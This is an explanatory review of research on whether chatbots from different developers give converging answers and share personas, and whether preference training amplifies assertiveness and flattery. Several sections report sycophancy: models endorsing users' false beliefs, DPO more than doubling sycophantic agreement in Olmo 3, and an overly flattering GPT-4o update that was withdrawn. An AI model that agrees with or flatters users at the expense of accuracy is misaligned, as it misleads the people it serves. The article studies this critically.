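# Do language models from different developers converge in behaviour, and do feedback loops amplify their assertiveness and flattery?

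## What convergence and amplification mean, and how assistants are trained

A language model is a program that predicts text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer a request instead of merely continuing it. Competing developers build these assistants separately, yet the assistants' answers are often similar in content and voice. Researchers have asked how similar the answers are, whether the similarity is growing, and which part of training produces it. Developers also train assistants partly on judgements of which answers people like, which may make the assistants more confident in tone or more flattering.

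The resemblance is plainest when models are asked for a metaphor. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) print three models' answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" and to reworded versions of it. Meta's Llama wrote that time is a river that "flows relentlessly", Google's Gemma described a river "relentlessly flowing", and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, described one that carries people along its current. The reworded requests also produced river metaphors. Those models date from 2024, but newer models give similar answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) put nearly the same request to 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 50 times each, and 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers included a river.

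Human writers have long compared time to a river too, so this example leaves most of the question open. The shared answer could come from the books and web pages that every developer trains on, or from a habit that later training has strengthened. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how assistants are trained and how researchers measure similarity.

### From text predictor to assistant

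Most commercial developers don't publish their training methods. The Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of training, which makes these models a convenient example.

In the first stage, a program is trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), largely from web crawls but also from many scientific papers. The program guesses each next token, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Llama 3.1 405B Base, given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text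 about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a deadline in a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, a model with post-training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

Base models and finished assistants are less distinct than they used to be. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning into a later part of base training, so comparing their base model with their finished assistant would not completely isolate the effect of post-training.

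Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The model is trained on requests paired with answers to imitate, and the conversational version of Olmo 3 used about 2.15 million of these pairs. The model still predicts the next token, but now within answers, and it learns to respond reliably in the form of an answer. The source of the example answers matters to whether different developers' assistants behave alike. Ettinger and colleagues replaced older answers by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers by GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. Olmo 3 therefore learned partly by imitating another developer's assistant, a practice known as distillation.

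The next stage of training uses preference data, which contains, for each request, one answer that a rater preferred and one that the rater rejected. In the original method the raters are people, but Olmo 3, which used about 260,000 requests at this stage, did not rely on human raters. In one part of its data, the preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected answer from a tiny one. In another, a GPT model judged the answers. Both procedures favoured longer answers. In a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, the preferred answer was longer by roughly 538 tokens or more, and models trained on such pairs become markedly wordier. Ettinger and colleagues therefore filtered the conversational pairs so that the two answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens.

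In classical RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses the preference data to train a reward model. It takes a request and an answer and returns a single score, r. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the most widely used version, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two scores fixes how often raters should prefer answer A to answer B:

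P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the scores are equal, raters split evenly. If A scores 1 point higher, they choose it about 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88 per cent.

In reinforcement learning, the assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty limits how much the assistant changes from the version that entered this stage. Shapira and colleagues express the balance between score and penalty with a number β, the optimisation pressure. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(β·r), where r is the answer's score.

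Suppose that an assistant initially gives plain and cheerful answers equally often, and that raters choose the cheerful one in 73 per cent of comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. With β = 1, the trained assistant is cheerful 73 per cent of the time. With β = 2 the figure is 88 per cent, and with β = 4 it is 98 per cent. The assistant is then almost always cheerful, although raters had only a moderate preference for cheerful answers and none asked for this result. More generally, Lambert writes that the reward is at best a proxy for what developers want, and that a model can over-optimise it.

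According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model directly on preferred and rejected answers, without using a reward model or generating new answers during training. Olmo 3 uses DPO, which raised the 32-billion-parameter version's score from 42.2 to 69.7 on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test scored by an AI judge.

In a last round of reinforcement learning, the team rewarded results that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and also included some general chat. The AlpacaEval score fell back to 59.8, while the mathematics scores rose steeply. The team then chose among candidate versions by benchmark results, answer length and a "vibe test", an informal trial by hand. This further selection step can favour a manner of speaking as easily as a skill.

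### Confidence, warmth and flattery

Lambert describes SFT as mostly about format and preference training as largely about style. "Style" covers several traits that people tend to confuse when discussing chatbots. The sentences below are invented replies to a user who believes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, when it is Canberra.

| Trait | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | How confidently the answer is worded, right or wrong | "It is Canberra, without any doubt." |
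| Calibration | The match between expressed confidence and the rate of being right | "I am about 80 per cent sure that it is Canberra." |
| Warmth | Friendliness and care in tone | "Lots of people mix those two up; it's Canberra." |
| Flattery | Praise beyond what the user has earned | "What a brilliant question! It's Canberra." |
| Sycophancy | Agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement | "Yes, you're right, it's Sydney." |

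Only the last reply misinforms the user. The assertive reply would be just as assertive if it named Sydney, so confidence of wording and accuracy need separate measurements. Calibration has to be measured over many answers. The 80 per cent reply is well calibrated if answers worded that way are right four times in five. Flattery becomes sycophancy when praise replaces a judgement the user needed, as when an assistant praises a business plan that will lose money.

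Shapira and colleagues use a narrower measure that suits experiments, the average rate at which a model endorses false beliefs that users signal in their prompts. They distinguish sycophancy from lack of competence. If a model would name Sydney as Australia's capital without any hint from the user, its agreement with a user who believes this is not evidence of sycophancy. A good test therefore also includes the question without the user's opinion.

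### Putting a number on likeness

An assistant can answer the same question differently each time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the more probable tokens. Suppose that after "Time is a" the model gives "river" 80 per cent and "thief" 20. Temperature 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged, 0.5 changes them to 94 and 6, and 2 changes them to 67 and 33. Another setting, top-p, excludes the least likely tokens. At a top-p of 0.9, the software draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90 per cent of the total. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers per model at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, and Schaeffer and colleagues did the same. These settings leave plenty of room for chance, though they exclude some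 rare continuations before the answers are compared.

Because answers vary, researchers can compare one model's answers with each other (intra-model repetition) or with those of other models (inter-model homogeneity). They usually use a separate model to convert each text into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers, or vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

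Some scored pairs from Jiang and colleagues illustrate the scale. Two elaborate river metaphors scored 0.864, and a river metaphor paired with a tapestry metaphor scored 0.592. But another pair of river metaphors scored 0.689, while a different river and tapestry pair scored 0.663. The score depends on length, wording and tone as well as the central idea, and near the middle of the scale it hardly distinguishes a shared metaphor from a different one.

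A similarity score also needs a baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to unrelated prompts have a median similarity of about 0.11, whereas answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt have a median of 0.70 to 0.72. A score of 0.75 between two answers to the same prompt is therefore unremarkable, but compared with 0.11, almost any two such answers would look like copies.

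### Similarity, convergence and amplification

Similarity is how close the answers of different models are at one date. Convergence means that the answers become more similar over time. Amplification means that a particular step makes a trait stronger in a model than it was before that step.

Similarity, convergence and amplification do not imply one another. Two model families whose answers had a similarity score of 0.80 in both 2023 and 2026 are similar but did not converge over that period. Amplification makes models less alike if each company's raters reinforce a different habit, and can make them more alike if all the raters prefer the same one.

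Showing that models are similar requires many prompts, repeated answers from each model and a sensible baseline. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) applies 25 textual measures to 18 models and places each result on a scale where 1 means that two models' answers differ no more than repeated answers from one model do, and 0 means that they differ as much as random pairs of answers. But the random pairs are drawn from all the prompts together, so most of them contain answers to different questions. The zero point therefore has the weakness that Schaeffer and colleagues criticise.

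Human answers to the same prompts are a more informative baseline. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes answers from about three people per prompt, alongside those from 23 models. The fair comparison is between how much answers vary across people and how much they vary across models, because one person can't answer the same question 50 times without remembering their earlier answers.

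Showing convergence requires all of this at two or more dates, with models of comparable size and the same prompts, settings and embedding model. Size matters because, in Jiang and colleagues' data, the smallest Qwen2.5 model repeated itself very closely (an average similarity above 0.9 among its own answers) on 1 per cent of prompts, and the largest did so on 48 per cent. Anyone who compared a small old model with a large new one could mistake an effect of size for a change over time.

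Evidence for amplification comes from measuring a model before and after one training step, with everything else held constant, which open pipelines make possible. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at successive stages and found that its rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the final reinforcement learning. Retraining on parts of the preference data narrowed the cause further, because pairs from a large and a small model produced more sycophantic agreement than pairs chosen by the GPT judge. This is good evidence about one step in one small model, but it doesn't show whether the increase would repeat in the next generation.

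### One step or a closed loop

A feedback loop exists when one model's outputs shape the data or ratings used to train the next. Users might give a flattering answer a thumbs-up, and the developer might train the next model on those ratings. Without such a link, each new model starts afresh, and the same training step adds the same amount of flattery each time.

A toy equation, meant purely as an illustration, makes the difference visible. Let d(n) be the strength of a trait after round n, measured from some neutral point, and let

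d(n+1) = k·d(n) + c

Here c is the push that every round adds regardless of history, such as a steady liking for praise among raters, and k is the share of the existing excess that the loop carries into the next round. If the trait starts at zero and c = 1, then with k = 0 there is no loop, and the trait is 1 after every round. With k = 0.5 the loop amplifies the trait, but the trait still levels off, going 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and approaching 2, which is c / (1 − k). With k = 1.5 it goes 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.1 and grows without limit, as it does for any k above 1.

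The second and third of these sequences both rise from the first round to the second, so comparing one model with its successor cannot distinguish them. At least three measurements are needed, because k is the ratio of one increase to the increase before it. Real traits do not follow the equation exactly, because no model can agree with more than 100 per cent of false claims and because developers intervene, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an overly flattering update of its GPT-4o model. Evidence for a loop has to include measurements over several rounds and a record that earlier outputs, or ratings of them, were used in later training. Ideally it would also include a comparison training run without those outputs or ratings, since a change in the training recipe could explain a rise between two releases just as well.

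## How similar the answers of different developers' models are

The phrase "artificial hivemind" comes from a study by Jiang and colleagues. They took 37,426 short English requests from WildChat, a public archive of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to separate open-ended requests, which have many good answers, from those with a single best answer. The 26,070 open-ended requests form a collection called Infinity-Chat. About 58 per cent of them ask for creative content, and 15 per cent ask for ideas.

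How much agreement to expect depends on how open a request is, so Jiang and colleagues showed each of their 100 test requests to three people. For 89 requests, at least two of the three judged the request open-ended. When asked how many reasonable answers a request allowed, people chose "more than 20" in 35 per cent of judgements and "fewer than 3" in 19 per cent. Independent human writers would therefore often agree on some of these requests too. But models' answers were only slightly more varied on the most open requests. Across 42 models, the average similarity was 0.800 for requests that at least one person thought had more than 20 answers, and 0.837 for the rest.

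Jiang and colleagues had more than 70 models answer each request 50 times, and their main results cover 25 of those models. They first measured how much each model repeated itself. In 79 per cent of combinations of model and request, the 50 answers had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Their only baseline was pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score far lower. They also tried min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety by adjusting the cut-off for unlikely tokens to the model's confidence. It produced fewer near-copies, but 61.2 per cent of pairs of answers still scored above 0.8.

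Answers from different developers' models were almost as similar. The average similarity between two models' answers was mostly between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max. Jiang and colleagues write these scores as percentages, but 81 per cent does not mean that the answers share 81 per cent of their words or ideas. Some phrases were identical. Asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two models also gave an identical motto for a self-help page, but both were Alibaba's Qwen models.

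Another test pooled all 1,250 answers to a request (50 from each of 25 models) and picked out the 50 most similar to each other. On average, these came from about eight models, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if each model had its own distinctive answer. Jiang and colleagues reported that the 1,250 answers to a request for a metaphor about time formed only two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

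### How much of the similarity comes from the request

Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and often a length, even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much similarity these shared features produce by themselves. They took answers from 43 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), which Jiang and colleagues had given them, and looked for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

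They identified pairs of answers with different ideas in two ways. For 50 requests, they grouped the answers' embeddings with a clustering algorithm and counted two answers from different groups as different ideas. For 15 requests, they had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read 100 answers per request and assign each answer to one core idea from its text alone. Among the pairs with different ideas, 32 per cent of those found by the first method and 20 per cent of those found by the second scored above 0.8. A score above 0.8 therefore does not by itself show that two answers express the same idea.

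Schaeffer and colleagues still found that the pairs Jiang and colleagues counted under min-p exceeded a similarity of 0.8 about 1.9 times as often as different-idea pairs identified by clustering, and 3.1 times as often as those identified by labelling. The min-p figure of 61.2 per cent describes pairs of answers from the same model, so this excess is good evidence that individual models repeat themselves, but it doesn't directly measure how similar different developers' models are.

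The lowest typical average similarity between two models, 0.71, is about the same as the median for answers with different ideas (0.70 to 0.72). DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o average 0.81, about 0.1 above that median. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from partly different models and requests, so small differences between them mean little. It suggests that some pairs of models from different developers are more alike than the shared request would make them, but the request could account for all of the similarity between other pairs.

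The stricter baseline could also hide some real similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues measured it on models' answers, so any writing style the models share would raise the baseline too. They checked this with answers to unrelated requests, which scored 0.111 when they came from one model and 0.109 when they came from two. Style evidently adds almost nothing to the score when the topics differ. It might still add something when the topic is the same, but measuring how much would require human answers to the same requests.

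The 50 most similar answers come from about eight models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that if a model's identity made no difference to its answers, 50 answers drawn from the pool would come from about 22 models. If the models were completely distinct, the number would be 1, and eight is closer to that than to 22. Nobody has measured the number for 25 writers known to be independent, so it is hard to say whether eight is high.

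### One image for time, with a long tail

The metaphor example gave a different result. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 list the images in each of their 750 newer answers about time. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them, a sculptor in 18.4 per cent, a pickpocket in 16.4 per cent and a weaver in 13.6 per cent. Rarer images included a glacier, a candle and a calligrapher. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because 132 answers listed more than one metaphor.

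The evidence for a second cluster is even weaker in the original data. Among 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues shared, 90.2 per cent included a river, 4.5 per cent a thief and only 3.3 per cent anything to do with weaving. The two clusters appeared in a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings. In the new data, such a plot kept only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation, and several clustering methods applied to the full embeddings found more than two groups. This correction doesn't make the models look more varied, though. When Schaeffer and colleagues kept only the 617 new answers that used a single metaphor, the river's share rose to 85.1 per cent.

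Time is also an unusually favourable example for the hivemind claim. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 11 other topics, including love, silence, food and the internet, all chosen before they collected any data. Of the 12 topics, time had the least varied answers when the researchers compared each model with itself, and the third least varied when they pooled the models. The most common idea on each topic accounted for an average of 48 per cent of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

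That share also depends on how the request is worded. When the prompt told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, or told it to avoid the metaphor most language models would choose, the most common idea's share fell to about 35 per cent. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not test the quality of the answers. Still, the result weakens Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that the remedy has to come from training, because they had tried a different sampling method but not a different prompt.

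The original study's most serious gap is its lack of human answers, without which it cannot show whether models write about rivers more often than people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts but dropped the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the river-and-weaver account may oversimplify and that embeddings may miss some of the variation.

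### Counting one-word answers

One-word answers avoid disputes about embeddings, because a program can check whether they match. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) sent 96 requests to 105 models from more than twenty developers, eight times each. Most of the requests have the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", and one is just "Pick a word." Two answers match if they are the same word after small corrections for capitals, plurals and spelling.

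Parikh scores each model by how surprising its answers are, given what all the other models answered. For an answer a, the surprisal in bits is

s(a) = −log₂((n(a) + 1) / (N + V))

Here n(a) is the number of times the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of their answers to the request, and V is the number of distinct answers, including those of the model under test. Adding 1 and V keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer.

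Parikh obtained 816 answers to the prompt "Pick a word", with 122 distinct words, and 372 of the answers (46 per cent) were "serendipity". Suppose one model gave "serendipity" in all eight of its runs. The other models then gave it 364 times in 808 answers, and the word's surprisal is −log₂(365/930), or about 1.35 bits. A word that no other model gave would score −log₂(1/930), or about 9.9 bits. Each extra bit means the answer is half as probable among the other models.

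A model's overall score is the average over all its answers. The scores run from 1.00 bit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model, to 5.30 bits for Microsoft's Phi-4. Twenty-seven models never gave an answer that no other model gave. The closest relatives also share some rare answers. Of the 105 models, 93 had at least one relative in the set. For 56 of those 93, the most similar model came from the same family, compared with about 43 expected from the models' general tendency to give common or rare answers. Developers' models keep some individuality, mostly in their uncommon answers.

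Most categories had a clear favourite. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of answers for trees, "hammer" 95 per cent for tools, and "rose" 92 per cent for flowers. The top answer made up at least 80 per cent of answers in 28 of the 96 categories, and its median share was 58 per cent. Agreement was much weaker for virtues, where the top answer, "honesty", had 23 per cent, and for countries, where the top answer had 31 per cent. When models did not give the top answer, they often gave the same alternative. Of the condiment answers other than "ketchup", 91 per cent were "mustard".

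Parikh found that small models, which might have a narrower vocabulary, do not explain the agreement. The 87 models from American frontier, Chinese and enterprise developers agreed slightly more than the whole group and answered "serendipity" 49 per cent of the time. The other 18, mostly small open models and models tuned for a particular persona, did so 28 per cent of the time, but their most common answer matched the larger group's in 82 of 96 categories. This match also makes it less likely that the agreement comes from counting many releases by the same developer (16 of the 105 models are GPT models).

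Asking for a single word doesn't seem to be the cause either. Parikh repeated the requests without that requirement and recorded the first answer each reply settled on. "Oak" was the answer in 95 per cent of replies and "rose" in 85 per cent. Names were an exception. The most common painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh, probably because Picasso fits more naturally into one word.

Word frequency has some influence on models' answers but doesn't explain their favourites. Parikh found that more common words tended to receive more answers within a category, but the most common word among the answers was the top answer in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it accounted for 4 of 828 vegetable answers. "Serendipity" ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. If models drew from the available answers in proportion to word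 frequency, the top answer's average share would be 12 per cent, but it was 63 per cent.

Part of the agreement depends on how companies run their models. Many newer models can generate reasoning before they answer. For 25 models that let users turn this off, Parikh found an average surprisal of 1.54 bits with the default settings and 2.10 without reasoning. Reasoning apparently makes the models' choices more conventional. The effect of temperature is harder to assess, because 47 of the 105 models showed no change when Parikh requested a temperature of zero through an intermediary service. The scores therefore describe the models with the companies' settings included.

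### Comparisons with people

For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with psychologists' records of what people name first when asked to list members of a category. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the people's. The models' answers were more concentrated than the people's in 18 of the 20 categories, with occupations and countries the exceptions. The table shows some individual answers, including those for these two categories.

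| Category | Answer | Share of models' answers | Share of people's first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Oak | 95% | 31% |
| Fruit | Orange | 0.4% | 14% |
| Vegetable | Tomato | 0.2% | 11% |
| Occupation | Doctor | 32% | 33% |
| Country | United States | 0.2% | 66% |

The people were American undergraduates in about 2004, so their agreement on the United States is unsurprising. People who share a background can give more uniform answers than models do. A broader population would probably have given more varied answers in most categories, which would widen the gap with the models.

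The students and the models did slightly different tasks. The students listed as many items as they could, and Parikh used the first from each list, while the models had to give a single word. Each model also contributed eight answers, so Parikh gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The top answer then averaged 75 per cent of the models' votes and 34 per cent of the people's. At those averages, two models drawn at random would both give the top answer about 56 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75), and two people about 12 per cent. The models used only a small part of the human range of answers but rarely went outside it, since 92 per cent of their votes went to answers that at least one person had also given.

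Models from different developers also give similar answers on creativity tests and questions of judgement. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) summarises an earlier study by Wenger and Yoed Kenett, *We're Different, We're the Same*, which used standardised creativity tasks. Models' responses were substantially more similar to one another than people's were, even after Wenger and Kenett controlled for differences in the structure of the responses. This control is important because assistants tend to lay out their answers alike, and similar layout could be mistaken for similar ideas.

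Numbers, like single words, can be compared without an embedding model. Patel and colleagues asked 26 models and 500 people for numbers, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home for repairs. The models and about half the people estimated a legally reasonable amount, while the rest of the people estimated an ideal one. The models' answers were more uniform than the people's, but often stayed within the range of human answers.

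Longer answers are harder to compare fairly, but *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* found that different models' answers were more alike than different people's. It tested 23 open-weight models from five families on 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages. The prompts and human answers came from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from two different people. The models' answers were more alike in every language except Basque. Of the 253 possible pairs of models, 245 scored above the human average. The other eight all involved very small models whose output in languages other than English was often nonsense, so their low scores are not a sign of creativity.

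In the same study, repeated answers from one model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from two different models. Asking a different model therefore produces more variety than asking the same one again, though still less than asking another person.

The models' answers were much longer than the people's, averaging 2,337 characters against 585, which weakens this comparison because length and orderly structure may themselves make answers more alike. For repetition within a single model, the gap with people hardly changed when the researchers cut every answer to 500 characters. That gap also appeared with two other embedding models and in a direct count of shared strings of letters, but the researchers did not run these checks on pairs of different models. The 0.093 difference between models and people is therefore likely to be real, but its size is uncertain.

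### Agreement on what matters in a text

In all these studies, people knew they were taking part in a task or contributing to a dataset, and shared instructions can make people more alike. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, instead used passages that readers of 120 web documents had highlighted for their own purposes, without instructions, on a platform that by default does not show readers each other's highlights. They had 18 models from 11 companies rank each document's sentences by importance, and kept the top fifth of the sentences.

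Readers and models both tend to choose sentences from certain positions in a text, such as the opening, so some overlap is unavoidable. Nakayashiki and Watanabe estimated the overlap that position and sentence length would produce, subtracted it from the actual overlap and divided the result by the number of sentences chosen. In a typical document of 70 sentences, where each reader or model chose 14, two readers had 4.1 sentences in common, 0.6 more than expected. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had 8.7 in common, 2.8 more than expected.

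However, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agree unusually closely. The median excess over all 153 pairs of models was 0.093, compared with 0.040 for two readers. In the same 14-sentence example, a typical pair of models would share about 1.3 extra sentences. Most pairs in this panel agreed more than two readers did, but 28 agreed less, and the smallest models agreed with each other about as much as readers did (0.041).

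These readers had no instructions, which makes them valuable but also makes the comparison less even. All the models were ranking sentences by importance, whereas one reader may highlight a quotation and another a fact to look up later. The selection procedure also favours the models, because Nakayashiki and Watanabe kept each model's highest-ranked sentences but a random sample of each reader's highlights. When they treated the models' choices in the same way as the readers', the gap between the pair of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 and a pair of readers halved to 0.082, which is still clearly above zero.

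### What survives a fair comparison

The hivemind claim holds up only as a comparison with people. Given the same open request, models from different developers usually give more similar answers than different people do. Each human comparison is flawed, because the people were students from two decades ago, volunteers who wrote much shorter answers, or readers with no common task. But no single flaw would explain all the results. The evidence is strongest for short answers, where the gap is large and the measurement does not rely on embeddings.

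For longer writing, the evidence supports a moderate difference between models and human authors, but its size is uncertain. The comparison with human authors covers only open-weight models, and the studies of metaphors and product descriptions written by the leading commercial assistants include no human answers. Answers to the Infinity-Chat requests from people shown to have written them without a chatbot would resolve much of the uncertainty.

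Stronger claims of similarity have less support. Two answers can have a similarity of 0.8 without containing the same idea, and the metaphors for time do not fall into two clusters. Similarity also varies by question, as models that agree almost completely when asked for a tree differ when asked for a virtue.

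## Which parts of persona and style models share

Two assistants can recommend the same book in different voices, so similar answers do not establish a shared persona (a stable character and manner). In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) tested persona directly in nine models from nine developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast. They avoided personality questionnaires because tests written to tell people apart may not measure anything real in a language model.

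Krishna and colleagues instructed each model to choose one of two named traits, for example "poetic" or "methodical", and answer in that style without revealing its choice. The pairs came from a list of 144 traits. Each model went through 10,256 rounds, so each trait came up about 142 times per model on average. A separate model, GLM-4.5 Air, then judged which trait the answer displayed. They chose this judge because it was close to a base model and so less likely to share an assistant's habits, though they note that base models free of assistant-style training are hard to find.

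The outcomes gave each trait an Elo score, the rating used in chess. A trait gains points for winning a round and loses points for losing one, and 1,000 is neutral. Sorting the traits by score ranks them for each model, and a rank correlation measures how well two rankings match (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). Across the 36 pairs of models, the correlations averaged 0.763. They ranged from 0.636, for Alibaba's Qwen3 and a small model called Trinity-Mini, to 0.906, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's ranking was less similar to that of OpenAI's older GPT-4o (0.831).

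The nine models' rankings were most similar for the traits they expressed most. "Structured" ranked first for six models and no lower than ninth for any, and "systematic", "methodical" and "analytical" were also near the top. Every model had "foolish" and "sycophantic" among its 15 lowest traits. The rankings differed most in the middle of the list, where the standard deviation of a trait's rank across models averaged 23 places, compared with 9 among the most expressed traits and 16 among the least expressed. It was 31 for "playful" and 37 for "poetic".

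That pattern is partly arithmetic, because a trait can average a rank near 1 only if almost every model puts it near the top, whereas models can disagree strongly about a trait with a middling average. A better comparison is with random rankings of 144 traits, which would give a standard deviation of about 42. Compared with that, the models agree somewhat even about traits in the middle of the list, but hardly at all about "poetic".

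In all nine models, traits typical of an assistant, such as "precise", scored higher than creative ones, such as "imaginative". The preference was strongest in GPT-5.1, whose creative traits averaged 757. On the usual Elo scale from chess, a trait with that score would be preferred to a neutral one, which scores 1,000, about 20 per cent of the time. Creative traits averaged closer to 1,000 in Grok, Qwen and Mistral's model.

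### Limits of naming the trait

"Sycophantic" is an insult, and a model can avoid it by choosing whatever else is on offer. Real sycophancy occurs when nobody has mentioned the word, so a model that ranks the trait near the bottom could still agree with a user who thinks Sydney is Australia's capital. OpenAI's own tests, which Krishna and colleagues cite, still found sycophantic answers from GPT-5, though in under 6 per cent of cases. The ranking experiment also stopped after one answer, so it could not detect a model that gives way when the user objects.

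Using one judge for all nine models is a separate problem. Structure is easier to see in a text than remorse. If GLM-4.5 Air tended to name whichever trait was more visible, it would choose "structured" for every model, and the correlations would rise even if the models differed. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased. They don't report how closely two runs of the same model correlate, which would show how high a correlation between models could be. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that assistants settle on a similar professional manner when they have to choose between named manners, but other evidence is needed about their ordinary behaviour.

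### Comfort and values

Replies to people in distress are a good test of whether models share a style, because there are many ways to be kind. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected replies to 101 Reddit posts. The replies came from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and from paid writers with a background in psychology. Annotators marked every phrase that used one of ten tactics, such as validating a feeling, giving advice or describing a similar personal experience.

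The models' replies followed a common sequence. They sometimes opened with sympathy, then restated the person's problem and validated their feelings. Advice or information came next, and the rest alternated between reassurance and more advice. This template matched 83 to 90 per cent of each model's replies and 40 per cent of the human ones. In the model replies it matched, it covered 85 to 92 per cent of the content.

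Because Gueorguieva and colleagues had fitted the template to these replies, they tested it again on replies to 1,000 other posts by GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. It matched 60 to 83 per cent of the models' replies but only 6 per cent of highly rated Reddit comments. The 6 per cent figure exaggerates the contrast, because 68 per cent of the commenters described their own experiences, which the template does not include. The paid writers are the better comparison because their task was more like the models'.

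People also use the tactics in the template. In the first study, the tactics that people used most were also the ones that models used most, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, but the models' replies varied far less. All three models restated the person's problem in at least 97 per cent of replies, and none claimed a similar experience. Readers still rated the models' replies as more empathic than people's. These are all older models, and Qwen's match with the template fell from 90 to 60 per cent between the two studies, so newer assistants may follow it less closely.

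Assistants also share some default values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India several answers to everyday requests and asked which they preferred. The answers differed along two dimensions from the World Values Survey: secular and rational values versus traditional and religious ones, and self-expression versus economic and physical security. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests freely and used GPT-4o to judge where each answer fell on these dimensions.

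In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular, self-expressive side. Only 41 per cent of people's scores fell within the region covered by the models' scores. The models leaned less strongly this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional and security-minded answers in Hindi.

People's values probably vary less than their scores do. Each person saw 20 requests, about 14 of which concerned these two dimensions, so each score rests on roughly seven choices and varies a good deal by chance. But chance can't explain why 21 models lean the same way. This shared leaning is a default, which a user can change by asking. When the researchers asked for four responses representing diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent.

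Models with that common outlook can still disagree when two respectable values conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that put two such values in conflict. In one, a user preparing for a board meeting wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility, Gemini to emotional depth, and the OpenAI and xAI models to efficiency.

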